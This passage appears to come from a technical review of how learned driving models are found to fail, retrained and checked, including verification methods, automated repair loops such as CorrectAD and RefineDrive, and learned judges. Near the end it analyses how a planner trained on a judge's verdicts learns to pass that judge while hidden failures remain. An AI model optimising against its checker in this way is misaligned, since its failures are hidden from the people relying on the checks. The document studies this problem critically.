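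In the upper half of the example, the stored range for h₂ is 0 to 1. If fine-tuning lowers its weight from 1 to 0.95, the new range is 0 to 0.9, which fits within the stored range, so the old proof still works. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 1.05, h₂ can reach 1.1 and the check fails, even though the network still never accelerates. A failed check therefore doesn't mean the network is unsafe. Engineers can widen the range that failed and see whether the result fits within a stored range later in the network. In the worst case, they have to verify the whole network again.

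The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track, and fine-tuned its network four times in succession. Checking the changed networks took 4.19% to 37.52% of the original proof time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The paper's headline figure of 0.16% comes from a different experiment, in which the weights stayed the same and the region of inputs grew.

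Because the available tools were limited, the proof covered only the layers after the convolutional ones, which process the image. The researchers defined the input region by recording the values the convolutional layers produced on their data, and they kept those layers fixed during fine-tuning. If the van repair changed how the car processes images, the recorded region would no longer apply and the team would have to start again.

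In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse the splits instead of the ranges. A verifier may need hundreds of splits like the one at x = 1, and it spends much of its time finding useful ones. Their tool, IVAN, starts with the splits that worked for the old network and drops those that helped little. The new network must have the same architecture. IVAN still completes a full proof or finds a counterexample, so a poor choice of splits slows verification but doesn't affect the verdict.

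On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds. The updates in these experiments only rounded the weights to save memory. When the researchers changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. At 10%, it was slower than starting from scratch for four of the five networks. The researchers argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than typical fine-tuning, but they didn't measure the speedup on retrained networks. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) mentions later work that also estimates how far to pursue each old split.

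Neither method helps much with the failure that prompted the retraining. The old model failed to yield to the pedestrian, so there can be no proof that it yields to reuse for the new model. Reusing proofs is a way to check for regressions in properties the old model satisfied.

### Computing a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur calculate a repair instead of retraining the network. They list inputs and the output required for each, then solve for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network produce all of those outputs.

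This is hard in an ordinary network because a weight affects both when a neuron switches on and how strong its output is. In the example, doubling the weight made h₂ switch on at 10 km/h instead of 20 and also made its output rise faster. The researchers separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first keeps its original weights and determines which neurons are on, while the second computes the output. If only one layer of the second copy is changed, the output changes in proportion, so finding the smallest repair becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

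Suppose the damaged network has to brake fully at 40 km/h. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes to the weights of h₁ and h₂ in the second copy, the requirement is

1 − 2Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ ≤ −1

One of the smallest solutions is Δ₂ = −1, which returns the weight from 2 to 1. But h₂ still switches on at 10 km/h, because the first copy determines when it switches on. Above this speed the output is now −x + (x − 1) = −1, so braking jumps from half to full at 10 km/h. The repair meets the requirement, and the car never accelerates towards the pedestrian, but at 15 km/h it now brakes fully, whereas before retraining it braked at 75%.

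The smallest change in weights is therefore not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their repairs avoid significant forgetting, but the guarantee covers only the listed inputs. It can cover infinitely many inputs if they form a simple region, which in practice means a line through the space of possible images or, for medium-sized networks, a plane. The blends between a clear image and a foggy one, for example, form a line. For the van, a team could guarantee the right output on every frame of the recording, but that would still be only an open-loop result.

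*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) presents a method that stores a certificate for each property already proved and uses the certificates to guide retraining, so that the new network keeps those properties. Its running examples are an ACAS Xu network and a network that reads handwritten digits.

### Proving properties of a stand-in

A complete driving system is too large for any of these methods. *QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a simple stand-in for the system and proves properties of that. The paper tests Interfuser, one of the learned models from the VIVAS experiment, in CARLA.

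Each of their scenarios has up to 12 parameters, such as a pedestrian's speed, the fog density and the height of the sun. For a run with parameter values θ, let ρ(θ) be the shortest distance between the car and another road user. The requirement is ρ(θ) ≥ 0.2 metres. QuantiVA then works as follows:

1. It simulates runs with random parameter values and trains a small network f to predict ρ(θ).
2. It simulates new runs and records λ, the largest difference between f(θ) and ρ(θ) in any of them.
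3. It tries to prove that f(θ) − λ ≥ 0.2 for every θ in the scenario's ranges.
4. If the proof fails, it improves f with more runs. If that doesn't help, it halves the range of the most influential parameter and repeats the process for each half.

A region is "PAC-model safe" if the proof succeeds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It is "PAC safe" if the proof fails but no run broke the requirement, and "unsafe" if at least one did. The number of new runs K has to satisfy

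ε ≥ (2/K) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

where ε is the tolerated error rate and 1 − η is the confidence. The researchers chose ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, which requires 1,582 runs.

Both "safe" verdicts guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that if someone draws parameter values uniformly at random from the region and runs the scenario in CARLA, the car will come closer than 20 centimetres to another road user at most 1% of the time. The proof in step 3 covers every parameter value, but only for the stand-in. By the calculation in the previous section, 688 random runs of the real system in which the car never came that close would support the same guarantee. The stand-in's main advantage is that it shows where in the region the car comes closest to others.

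Interfuser was at least PAC safe in five of nine cases: two of emergency braking, two of following a pedestrian and one of a pedestrian crossing. The other four had counterexamples. In the unsafe pedestrian crossing, one half of the parameter space contained 591 counterexamples and the other 144. Interfuser was more likely to get too close in clear air than in fog, perhaps because it drives more cautiously in fog.

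As a check, the researchers spent up to 14 days searching for failures in each of the four braking and following cases. They found none in three cases. In the fourth, where the verdict was PAC safe, they found six failures in 3,150 runs. This is consistent with a guarantee that tolerates a 1% failure rate, but it means a region labelled "safe" can contain known failures. All six were outside the part of that region with the stronger verdict.

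The verdicts also depend on the requirement and the parameter ranges. In the pedestrian crossing that counted as safe, Interfuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a red light that didn't exist. In the emergency braking cases, the car ahead was travelling at no more than 9 km/h. The method assumes that CARLA gives the same result for the same parameter values, which isn't always true.

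The simulations took an average of 390 hours per case, and the proofs about 3 seconds. After retraining, the old simulations no longer describe the car. QuantiVA's mathematics would let a team keep the old stand-in and measure a new λ with 1,582 runs of the retrained car, which would take about 62 hours for each region. If the proof still succeeded with the new λ, the guarantee would apply to the new weights. Li and colleagues didn't try this because they tested only one set of weights.

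### Larger networks and real roads

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) proved properties of four networks that steer a car in the CARLA simulator directly from camera images. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons each. To keep them small enough to verify, the researchers trained each one to imitate a larger, unverified network. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car drove at a constant 32 km/h.

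For each of many positions along a road, the researchers took a clear image and one from the same spot in fog, at night or in low sun. They then described every strength of the disturbance with a single number s between 0 and 1:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_disturbed − x_clear)

The verifier calculated how far the disturbance could shift the steering, averaged over the road. The researchers compared this with the shift they estimated would take the car out of its lane. On each road, they compared a network trained only on clear images with a wider one trained on all conditions, much as a developer might compare a model before and after a repair.

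| Road and condition | Clear images only: drive | Clear images only: proof | All conditions: drive | All conditions: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, fog | pass | yes | pass | yes |
| Highway, night | fail | no | pass | yes |
| Highway, low sun | fail | no | pass | yes |
| City road, fog | fail | no | pass | no |
| City road, night | fail | no | pass | no |
| City road, low sun | fail | no | pass | yes |

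The proofs agreed with the drives in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, the network stayed within the limit at any constant strength of fog or darkness, but not if the strength could vary in the worst possible way along the road.

Other results suggest that a bound on average steering is only a rough guide to where the car will go. With the network trained on clear images, full-strength fog on the city road shifted the average steering by only 69% of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The researchers point out that the shift exceeds the limit at 41% fog strength, but the laps took place in full-strength fog, so this doesn't explain why the car failed. The other network has a proof for low sun on the same road, but the car still drifted the full 67 centimetres to the edge of its lane.

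These networks are still tiny compared with vision-language-action models, which often have billions of weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of the classifier's 18 tasks involve changing only one pixel. The competition's object detector is a simplified version of a well-known one, with a much smaller core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that formal verification of end-to-end driving models is much less developed than benchmarking.

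Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still have to define the inputs a proof should cover. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Researchers often start from a recorded image and allow each pixel to change slightly. The competition's tasks for traffic-sign networks do this with three photographs per network. Such a proof doesn't cover the same sign seen from another angle.

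Formulas for weather can also give misleading results. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula that looked fairly similar to CARLA's fog, but the network reacted to it far more strongly. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

A second network can also define the inputs. One set of problems in the competition uses a network that generates an image of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier analyses this network together with one that estimates the distance, so the region has only five dimensions. A team could train a similar network to generate images of pedestrians behind vans. The proof would then cover every image the network can generate, but not real pedestrians who look different from those in the images.

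Even a proof that the perception network detects every such pedestrian would not show that the car yields. To prove that, the team would also need mathematical descriptions of the planner, the vehicle and the pedestrian's movements, and the proof would be only as reliable as those descriptions.

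## Automated systems that find failures and retrain the model

Several research groups have automated most of the work of finding failures, collecting data and retraining. Their systems differ in how they find failures, where the new training data comes from, which weights they change and how they check that retraining worked. The evidence that it worked is often weaker than it appears from the papers' headline figures.

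AIDE, a data engine for object detection from 2024, is an early example. According to Ma and colleagues, it identifies what a detector gets wrong, retrieves similar images from existing recordings, labels them automatically, retrains the detector and verifies the result. This could help a car that doesn't recognise half-hidden people, but not one that recognises them and keeps driving, because AIDE doesn't retrain the planner.

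### Generating new footage of familiar scenes

CorrectAD, the system that Ma and colleagues built, retrains end-to-end planners. It takes over the work of a carmaker's product managers and data team:

1. The planner produces a path for each recorded scene. A path that comes too close to another road user or a barrier counts as a failure.
2. PM-Agent, a program based on the language model GPT-4o, receives the camera images with the planned path drawn in. It classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, then describes it in more detail.
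3. PM-Agent turns the description into a data requirement, such as dimly lit scenes with unclear road markings.
4. It searches the training set for scenes that fit, and takes over their captions and layouts (the positions of road users and road lines).
5. A video generator called DriveSora produces new footage for those captions and layouts, from all six cameras.
6. The planner trains on the old and new footage together, and the cycle starts again.

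The diagnosis in step 2 is crude. The three categories come from 27 failures that experts had explained in words. PM-Agent chose the right category about 92% of the time, but "foreground" could cover both a half-hidden pedestrian and a car cutting in. In the paper's example of a collision in the rain, the experts and PM-Agent both give a slippery road as the cause. But a failure here only means that a planned path came too close to something in a recording, and that calculation doesn't include tyre grip.

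Step 4 also limits what CorrectAD can fix. The CorrectAD paper criticises systems like AIDE because they can only retrieve what the existing data contains, but CorrectAD shares some of this weakness because its layouts also come from existing scenes. If nobody in the training set steps out from behind a van, DriveSora has no such layout to work from.

The researchers tested CorrectAD on UniAD, an open-source planner, using the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. They also retrained UniAD on other data, which helps to show whether the choice of data made the difference. The figures are averages over planning horizons of one to three seconds:

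| Data added for retraining | Collision rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original UniAD) | 0.31% | 1.03 m |
| Copies of random training scenes | 0.35% | 1.09 m |
| Generated footage, without PM-Agent | 0.31% | 1.06 m |
| Scenes chosen by PM-Agent, without generated footage | 0.29% | 1.03 m |
| Both (CorrectAD) | 0.19% | 0.98 m |

Neither half of the system achieved much on its own. The benefit was smaller for a second planner, VAD, whose collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.20%. When the researchers adapted AIDE to planning, it brought UniAD's collision rate to 0.28% and left VAD's at 0.22%.

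The paper's headline claim is that CorrectAD corrects 62.5% of the failures on nuScenes. Its own counts for UniAD don't support this:

| Round | Still failing from the round before | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The 62.5% figure can't be a share of the original 22 failures, because 62.5% of 22 isn't a whole number. It matches 10 of the 16 failures in the last round, but those ten are the ones that remained. That round repaired the other six, or 37.5%. Over all three rounds, retraining repaired 16 failures and caused 8 new ones, so the total fell from 22 to 14, or by 36%. The number of new failures grew from round to round, and the paper stops after the third.

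Ma and colleagues also tried CorrectAD on an in-house planner, with 3 million training scenes and 600,000 validation scenes. These results are the developer's own, from data that outsiders can't inspect. According to the abstract, the collision rate fell by 27%. The results table for this planner contains no collision rate, but it shows a 27% fall in average path error, from 0.85 to 0.62 metres.

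Almost all of these results are open-loop. The paper describes one further test, on NAVSIM, as closed-loop. In that test, CorrectAD raised another planner's score from 83.8 to 84.7, but in NAVSIM the model produces a single four-second plan and never has to react to its consequences. CorrectAD also counts only collisions as failures, so a retrained planner that avoids a pedestrian by driving onto the pavement would count as repaired. The paper lists this narrow definition of failure as a limitation.

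### Choosing recorded scenes with a language model

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Failures to Fixes*, retrain on existing drives instead of generating new ones. Their system, SERA, starts by running the model in CARLA and logging events such as a red light it ran. A language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, summarises the logs as a set P of failure patterns, for example late braking near junctions. SERA then scores every scenario s in a bank of 1,000 recorded drives:

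r(s) = (1/|P|) × Σ φ(T_s, p), summed over the patterns p in P

T_s is a text description of the scenario's weather, time, place and traffic, and φ measures how similar that description is to a failure pattern. Because r(s) is an average, a scenario that loosely resembles every pattern can outrank one that matches a single rare pattern exactly. In a second step, which the paper calls reflection, the language model reviews the selection, replaces duplicates and adds scenarios for patterns that are still missing. The driving model then trains for two passes on the final selection.

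The researchers tested four models on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. One of them, AD-MLP, never completed a route successfully, with or without SERA. These are the success rates of the others:

| Model | Before retraining | Random scenarios | First selection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 8.12% | 6.85% | 7.52% | 9.58% |
| VAD | 8.51% | 7.10% | 7.90% | 9.89% |
| TCP | 22.34% | 20.00% | 21.20% | 23.92% |

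Xia and colleagues conclude that choosing scenarios by failure pattern helps, because their first selection did better than a random one. However, retraining on either selection left the models worse than before. Only the selection made after reflection improved them, and for UniAD the gain was about three more routes out of 220. Results of simulated driving tests vary enough between runs to produce a difference of that size by chance.

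The reported gains in giving way, 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points for the three models in the table, are hard to explain. Huang and colleagues count only ten routes that test giving way in version 0.0.3 of the benchmark, so with one run per route, the success rate can change only in steps of ten points. The figures could be averages over many runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the test routes were properly held out. It separates the routes used to find failures from the bank of training scenarios, but it doesn't identify any failure-finding routes other than the 220 in the final test. If the same routes served both purposes, failures on the test routes determined the training data. That would be acceptable for checking whether the car now passes where it used to fail, but Xia and colleagues report only averages and a few illustrated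 examples, not how many of the failed routes the retrained models completed.

### Correcting a failed path as little as possible

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes both the failures and the corrections from simulation and uses no language model to explain the failures. It starts with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language-action model trained on recorded human driving, runs it on NAVSIM's training scenes, and collects every plan that causes an at-fault collision or leaves the drivable area.

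RefineDrive records when a collision happens, what kind of object the car hits and where that object appears in the camera image. This record is more reliable than a language model's guess, though it describes the collision and not why the driving model planned it. RefineDrive discards the case if it can't locate the object in the current image. This probably removes failures like the van incident, in which the car should have slowed down before the pedestrian came into view.

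To find a correction, the system searches a bank of paths that human drivers took elsewhere. It represents each path τ by a list φ(τ) of normalised positions and headings, and measures the difference between two paths as

d(τ₁, τ₂) = ‖φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)‖

The search starts among paths with a similar pattern of movement. It accepts the nearest one that hits nothing, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision in the current scene. It chooses the nearest because most of a failed plan may be fine, so the model should change no more than necessary. But these conditions don't require the car to yield, so for the pedestrian behind the van the nearest acceptable path could be a slight swerve.

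The model trains on 32,650 such cases. Given the scene and its own failed path, it learns to produce the description of the failure and then the corrected path. It does this only during training. On the road, it receives only the scene and plans directly.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model proposes several paths for a scene, and training reinforces those with an above-average reward:

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

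F is 1 if the path meets all three safety conditions and 0 otherwise. S ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with larger safety margins and later violations. P measures progress, also from 0 to 1. An unsafe path can score at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, so progress can't make up for a collision.

Sun and colleagues tested the result on NAVSIM scenes that they had kept out of training. All the scores below are out of 100, and higher is better:

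| Version | Overall | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 87.7 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Corrections only | 88.6 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 91.2 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| Both, with the overall score as reward | 91.1 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| Both, with reward R (RefineDrive) | 91.7 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 |

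RefineDrive trains on two kinds of failure, collisions and leaving the road, and it raised the overall score by 4 points. There is good evidence that it repaired failures of the second kind, since the shortfall from a perfect score for staying on the road fell from 4.2 points to 1.8. The collision score rose by only 0.1 points, which is almost no evidence of a repair.

With reinforcement learning alone, the overall score rose by 3.5 points, but the collision score worsened from 98.6 to 97.8. A developer who checked only the overall score could have released a model that collides more often than the old one.

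Training on corrections seems to have prevented this. The choice of correction may also matter. When the researchers used the human driver's path in each scene instead of the nearest safe path, the final overall score was almost the same (91.6), but the collision score was 98.1. These differences between single results are only a few tenths of a point, and another round of training with the same data might change them.

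### Measuring the failures again after each round

The pedestrian test by Luo and colleagues is part of a larger system. A developer first names a capability the model should have, such as yielding to a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. The system then finds the conditions under which the model fails to do this and generates more training data for those conditions. It doesn't discover new kinds of failure, because the developer specifies the capability in advance.

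In the first round, the system builds 500 pedestrian scenarios from 100 reconstructed street scenes, spread evenly over four ranges of time to collision. Each scenario has a copy without the pedestrian. A hand-written expert program demonstrates the correct driving, and the model trains on a mix of 20% generated and 80% original data. The system then tests the model on 200 development scenarios in 20 other scenes. The model's failure rates in the four ranges form the "failure map".

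The map determines the next 400 scenarios. If m(b) is the failure rate in range b, that range receives the share

q(b) = max(m(b), 0.05) / Σ max(m(b′), 0.05)

where the sum covers all four ranges. With failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the next round would contain 160, 120, 80 and 40 scenarios. The minimum of 0.05 ensures that the system keeps generating some scenarios even for a range the model no longer fails.

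A retrained version normally replaces the previous one only if it avoids more collisions in the development scenarios. It also must not brake unnecessarily in more than 10% of the checks without a pedestrian, and its error on ordinary recordings must be no more than 10% above the original model's. The researchers set aside another 20 scenes, with 200 scenarios, and used them only for the final results.

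For ReCogDrive, one of the two vision-language-action models, the share of collision-free plans rose from 39.0% to 66.7% in the first round and to 76.5% over the next four rounds. The first round had no failure map, so almost three quarters of the improvement came just from training on scenarios of this type.

To measure what the map added, Luo and colleagues trained several versions from the same first-round model, with the same total amount of training:

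| How the system chose later scenarios | Plans without a collision |
|---|---|
| Failure map, updated after each round | 75.1% |
| Failure map from the first round only | 72.3% |
| Equal numbers for each range | 69.1% |

Training in a single stage on the data from the last row gave 69.5%, so dividing the training into rounds made no difference by itself. The 2.8-point difference between updating the map and freezing it amounts to about 30 of the 1,089 plans tested. Several plans come from each scenario, so the advantage of updating the map is less certain than it would be with 1,089 independent plans.

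An automated loop can keep accepting worse models if its check is wrong. Here, the checks between rounds were open-loop, so the acceptance rule accepted the version of AutoVLA, the other vision-language-action model, that hit the pedestrian more often in closed loop than the original did.

The researchers then used the same method to teach both models to stop and yield at stop signs. They did this once from the original models and once from the models already retrained for pedestrians:

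| Model and starting point | Stops before the line: before | Stops before the line: after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 10.0% | 89.7% |
| AutoVLA, retrained for pedestrians | 21.5% | 59.9% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| ReCogDrive, retrained for pedestrians | 0.3% | 35.8% |

The second repair undid little of the first. AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans in the pedestrian test fell from 57.9% to 56.9%, and ReCogDrive's from 76.5% to 73.3%. But the second repair was much less effective in models that had already received the first. This could become a problem because developers have to repair many failures in succession, though two models and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

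A model can learn to stop before the line more often without yielding much more often. The system chose among versions by how often they stopped before the line, and that rate improved. But when it started from the original ReCogDrive, the yielding rate only went from 58.8% to 59.2% over the four rounds.

### Repairs that involve code or people

AgentMoT, which Huang and colleagues tested on both versions of Bench2Drive, repairs code as well as weights. Its network can plan a path or hand over to programs called skills, such as one that yields to emergency vehicles. After the system fails on a training route, a GPT model examines the record and attributes the failure to the planning network, to a poor choice between the available options, or to a skill. If a skill is at fault, a coding agent edits it and the researchers review the edit. The system then drives the training routes again and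 uses the results to retrain the parts that choose between the network and the skills. The path-planning weights stay fixed in this phase.

The full system succeeded on 188 of the 220 routes of version 0.0.3, but on only 162 with the skills switched off. The skills therefore help a great deal, but this comparison doesn't show how much the repairs contributed, because it doesn't test the skills as they were before the coding agent changed them. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the system later passed the training runs that had led to the changes.

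Other systems find failures in recorded driving or human interventions. According to Luo and colleagues, World Engine (2026) identifies failure-prone situations in real driving logs, reconstructs them and generates new traffic behaviour for further training. TakeVLA (2026) learns from moments when an expert took over from the model. Luo and colleagues object that these methods miss failures if the data contains no events that would expose them. In the van example, a model may have driven past thousands of parked vehicles without anyone stepping out.

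A company with a large fleet has more such events to learn from. Waymo uses them in its production loop, which is built around its Critic, but the information about this loop is self-reported and doesn't establish how often the repairs work.

### How the systems checked their repairs

The published checks differ in ways that a single success rate would hide:

| System | Scenarios in the check | Open or closed loop | Regressions | Repeated training runs |
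|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectAD | validation scenes, with failures followed from round to round | open | new collisions counted | not reported |
| SERA | 220 mixed routes, possibly the ones that revealed the failures | closed | averages by driving skill | not reported |
| RefineDrive | held-out scenes of all kinds | open (no replanning) | average scores only | not reported |
| Failure-driven flywheel | held-out members of the same failure family | both, plus a few track drives | scenes without a pedestrian, and average error on recordings | not in the main results |
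| AgentMoT | held-out routes of all kinds | closed | no count of lost passes | not reported |

The flywheel has the best evidence of a repair. Its held-out scenarios belong to the failure family that the retraining was meant to fix, and it uses scenes without a pedestrian to check for unnecessary braking. But the results are rates, so they don't show how many scenarios the old model passed and the new one fails.

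CorrectAD is the only system whose published results separate repairs from new failures. It had one new failure for every two repairs, which cannot be seen from its lower average collision rate.

The main evidence for SERA, RefineDrive and AgentMoT is a higher average score over mixed driving. That score can rise because the original failures are gone, but also because the car makes more progress or drives better elsewhere. In RefineDrive's experiments, the average score rose while the collision score fell. AgentMoT's high success rate is good evidence that the system drives well on Bench2Drive, but it is little help in judging whether a particular repair worked.

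Without repeated training runs, a small gain such as SERA's three extra routes could be due to the random seed. The seed is unlikely to explain ReCogDrive's rise from 39.0% to 76.5%.

Most of what is missing would be easy to add, because each of these systems already has a record of the failures it used for retraining. Its developers could rerun those cases, along with held-out variants, and report repairs and regressions separately.

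## How far the loop can be automated

Software can do much of the work in every step from noticing a failure to releasing a retrained model. People still have to say what the car should have done, and most of the steps depend on their answer.

### From noticing to retraining

Detecting failures is easy to automate if a rule defines them. Software can search every log for collisions, hard braking or moments when a safety driver took over. Such a search would not find the near miss behind the van, because the car neither braked nor touched the pedestrian. Somebody has to decide that passing 60 centimetres in front of a person is a failure, or train a critic to flag such events. Chang and colleagues write that many teams still gather and filter feedback by hand or with improvised methods, and they list automatic prioritisation as an open research problem.

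Algorithms can also sort failures into groups, although systems such as SAFE miss some of the causes. Foretellix's assistant looks for combinations of conditions, such as dense traffic on a curved road in poor light, in which worrying events are more common than across the whole fleet. With thousands of conditions to combine, some combinations will stand out by chance. A program that checks 1,000 combinations at the 5% significance level will flag about 50 even if none of them matters, so an engineer has to decide which groups of failures are worth fixing.

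Diagnosis is harder to automate. CorrectAD's language model usually picked the right category of cause, but it had only three to choose from, and Bug2Scenario needed human reviewers to confirm that a variant had kept the original mechanism. Chang and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely studied how to tell whether a model fails because it lacks data or because it has not learned from the data it has. They suggest checking how much training data covers the conditions of the failure. If the training set already contains 5,000 examples of people stepping out from behind vans, another 500 will probably not help, and the team should change the model or the training method.

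Generators can now supply most of the new data, but someone still has to specify how the car should behave in it. In Luo and colleagues' flywheel, a hand-written program demonstrated when to brake, so its programmers decided how cautious the car should be. Foretellix proposes generating variations of problem scenarios for both training and validation. This avoids sending out a test fleet, but a team that splits the variations randomly between the two uses will test the model on near-copies of its training scenes.

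The training run needs no supervision, but people choose the mix of old and new data and write the rule for accepting the retrained model. A bad rule can accept a worse model, as happened with AutoVLA.

### Deciding whether a run passed

Software can check ten thousand runs against a pass criterion overnight, but it can't determine whether the criterion matches what the team wanted. People have to make sure, for example, that the rule for the van requires the car to yield, not just keep its distance.

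Foretellix argues that AI should help engineers interpret test data but should not decide whether a run passed or whether the car is safe. Fixed rules let engineers trace every verdict to a particular run and measurement, and get the same verdict if they repeat the calculation. The company sells software that works this way, so it has an interest in the argument. It expects the industry to keep debating the question as the technology matures.

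Fixed rules can be consistently wrong, however. The newer version of the NAVSIM benchmark uses a score called EPDMS:

EPDMS = (product of the hard-rule scores) × (weighted average of the soft-rule scores)

The hard rules cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The soft rules cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. A car breaks the lane-keeping rule if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, even if it is moving over to pass a stopped truck. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's test recordings averaged only 0.90 out of 1, with their lowest marks for lane keeping and progress.

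Song and colleagues therefore trained a vision-language model to choose the better of two paths for the same scene. Its inputs are camera images, an overhead map showing both paths, and the paths' lane-keeping and progress scores. They tested it on 1,166 pairs chosen because the fixed rules were likely to misjudge them. The model's choice matched a human annotator's on 76.0% of the pairs, compared with 41.4% for EPDMS.

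That 76% is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's main author was the only annotator, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 78% of the pairs, so always choosing that path would have done slightly better than the model, though a real test has no such path to choose. When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, the model made the same choice in only 81.8% of cases. Another model, GPT-5, had also labelled many of the training pairs.

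Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, combine a learned judge with fixed rules. A vision-language model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules apply, and ordinary code then calculates the scores. In a simplified form,

score = Σ g_m × w_m × s_m / Σ g_m × w_m

where s_m is the score for rule m, w_m is its weight, and g_m is 1 if the judge considers the rule relevant and 0 if it does not. Suppose a car crosses a lane line to get around a stopped truck and does everything else perfectly. With four equally weighted rules, it scores 0.75 if lane keeping counts and 1 if the judge switches that rule off.

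The full formula multiplies the score by the hard rules, as EPDMS does, but the judge can switch those rules off too. If it mistakenly switched off the collision rule, a car that hit someone could still get a perfect score. The judge's instructions require the collision rule whenever other road users or obstacles are visible, but a team could prevent this mistake by making the rule permanent.

To train and test DriveJudge, the researchers collected clips in which human drivers had scored badly under the fixed rules, and asked annotators whether the driving was nevertheless reasonable. The table shows how often each judge scored a reasonable clip higher than an unreasonable one. It also shows how often each judge chose the preferred path in the DriveCritic pairs, after the researchers had removed 304 ambiguous pairs. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

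| Judge | Reasonable clip scored higher | Preferred path chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (EPDMS) | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.1, without extra training | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (clips) and GPT-5 (pairs), without extra training | 48.6% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | – | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The general-purpose models did little better than guessing, though newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the clips correctly at one threshold, but a judge that approved every clip would have scored the same, because 76.7% of the clips were reasonable. DriveJudge reached 84.0%, so it misclassified about one clip in six. The clips were deliberately difficult, and a judge would probably agree with people more often on ordinary driving.

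Learned judges can agree with people much more closely when the task is easier. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model graded written answers about driving videos by comparing them with reference answers. Its agreement with human graders on 100 answers was 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the judge only had to recognise a match with correct answers that people had already written, and no such reference exists for a retrained car's new path past the van.

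Fixed rules seem better than a learned judge for checking the repair of a known failure. The team knows what went wrong and can usually write down what the car should have done, including how much progress it must make when nobody is in the way. A learned judge is more useful for finding odd behaviour that no rule describes, such as an unexpected regression. An engineer can then review what it flags and write a rule if needed.

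### When the judge also trains the car

Song and colleagues suggest that their model could guide reinforcement learning for planners, and the DriveJudge researchers have the same plan, but neither group has tried it yet. If a team used the same judge for training and checking, the judge's mistakes would be much harder to find.

Suppose a car fails 200 of 10,000 scenarios, and the judge detects 180 of the failures. The team retrains the car on the judge's verdicts until the judge finds no more failures. In the best case, retraining has fixed all 180 and changed nothing else. The car still fails 20 scenarios, and the judge passes all of them. The judge's miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%, although the judge has not changed. Its measured agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of how well it can check a car trained on its verdicts.

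The real result could be worse, because reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour the judge rates as acceptable. If the judge accepts too much swerving, the model may learn to swerve more.

People can review a sample of the passes, but they would need to check about 1,400 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 hidden failures. A separate judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges built on the same vision-language model may both miss a half-hidden pedestrian, and a fixed rule may miss her too if it takes her position from the car's object list. In simulation, the rule can use her true position instead. Road logs don't contain that record, so someone may have to watch the video.

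Software can block a release that fails a fixed test, but people have to decide which regressions to tolerate. A learned judge could quantify the trade-off between injuries and hard stops, but somebody would still have to defend that number after a crash.

### Repairing single failures or whole categories

Because people limit the pace of the loop, the number of rounds it needs matters. Chang and colleagues, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue that developers who react to one failure at a time will take too long to find and fix the rare ones. They want developers to start from written requirements, break them into conditions such as "yield to public service vehicles" or "drive in low visibility", and retrain the model for a whole condition whenever one failure reveals a weakness in it.

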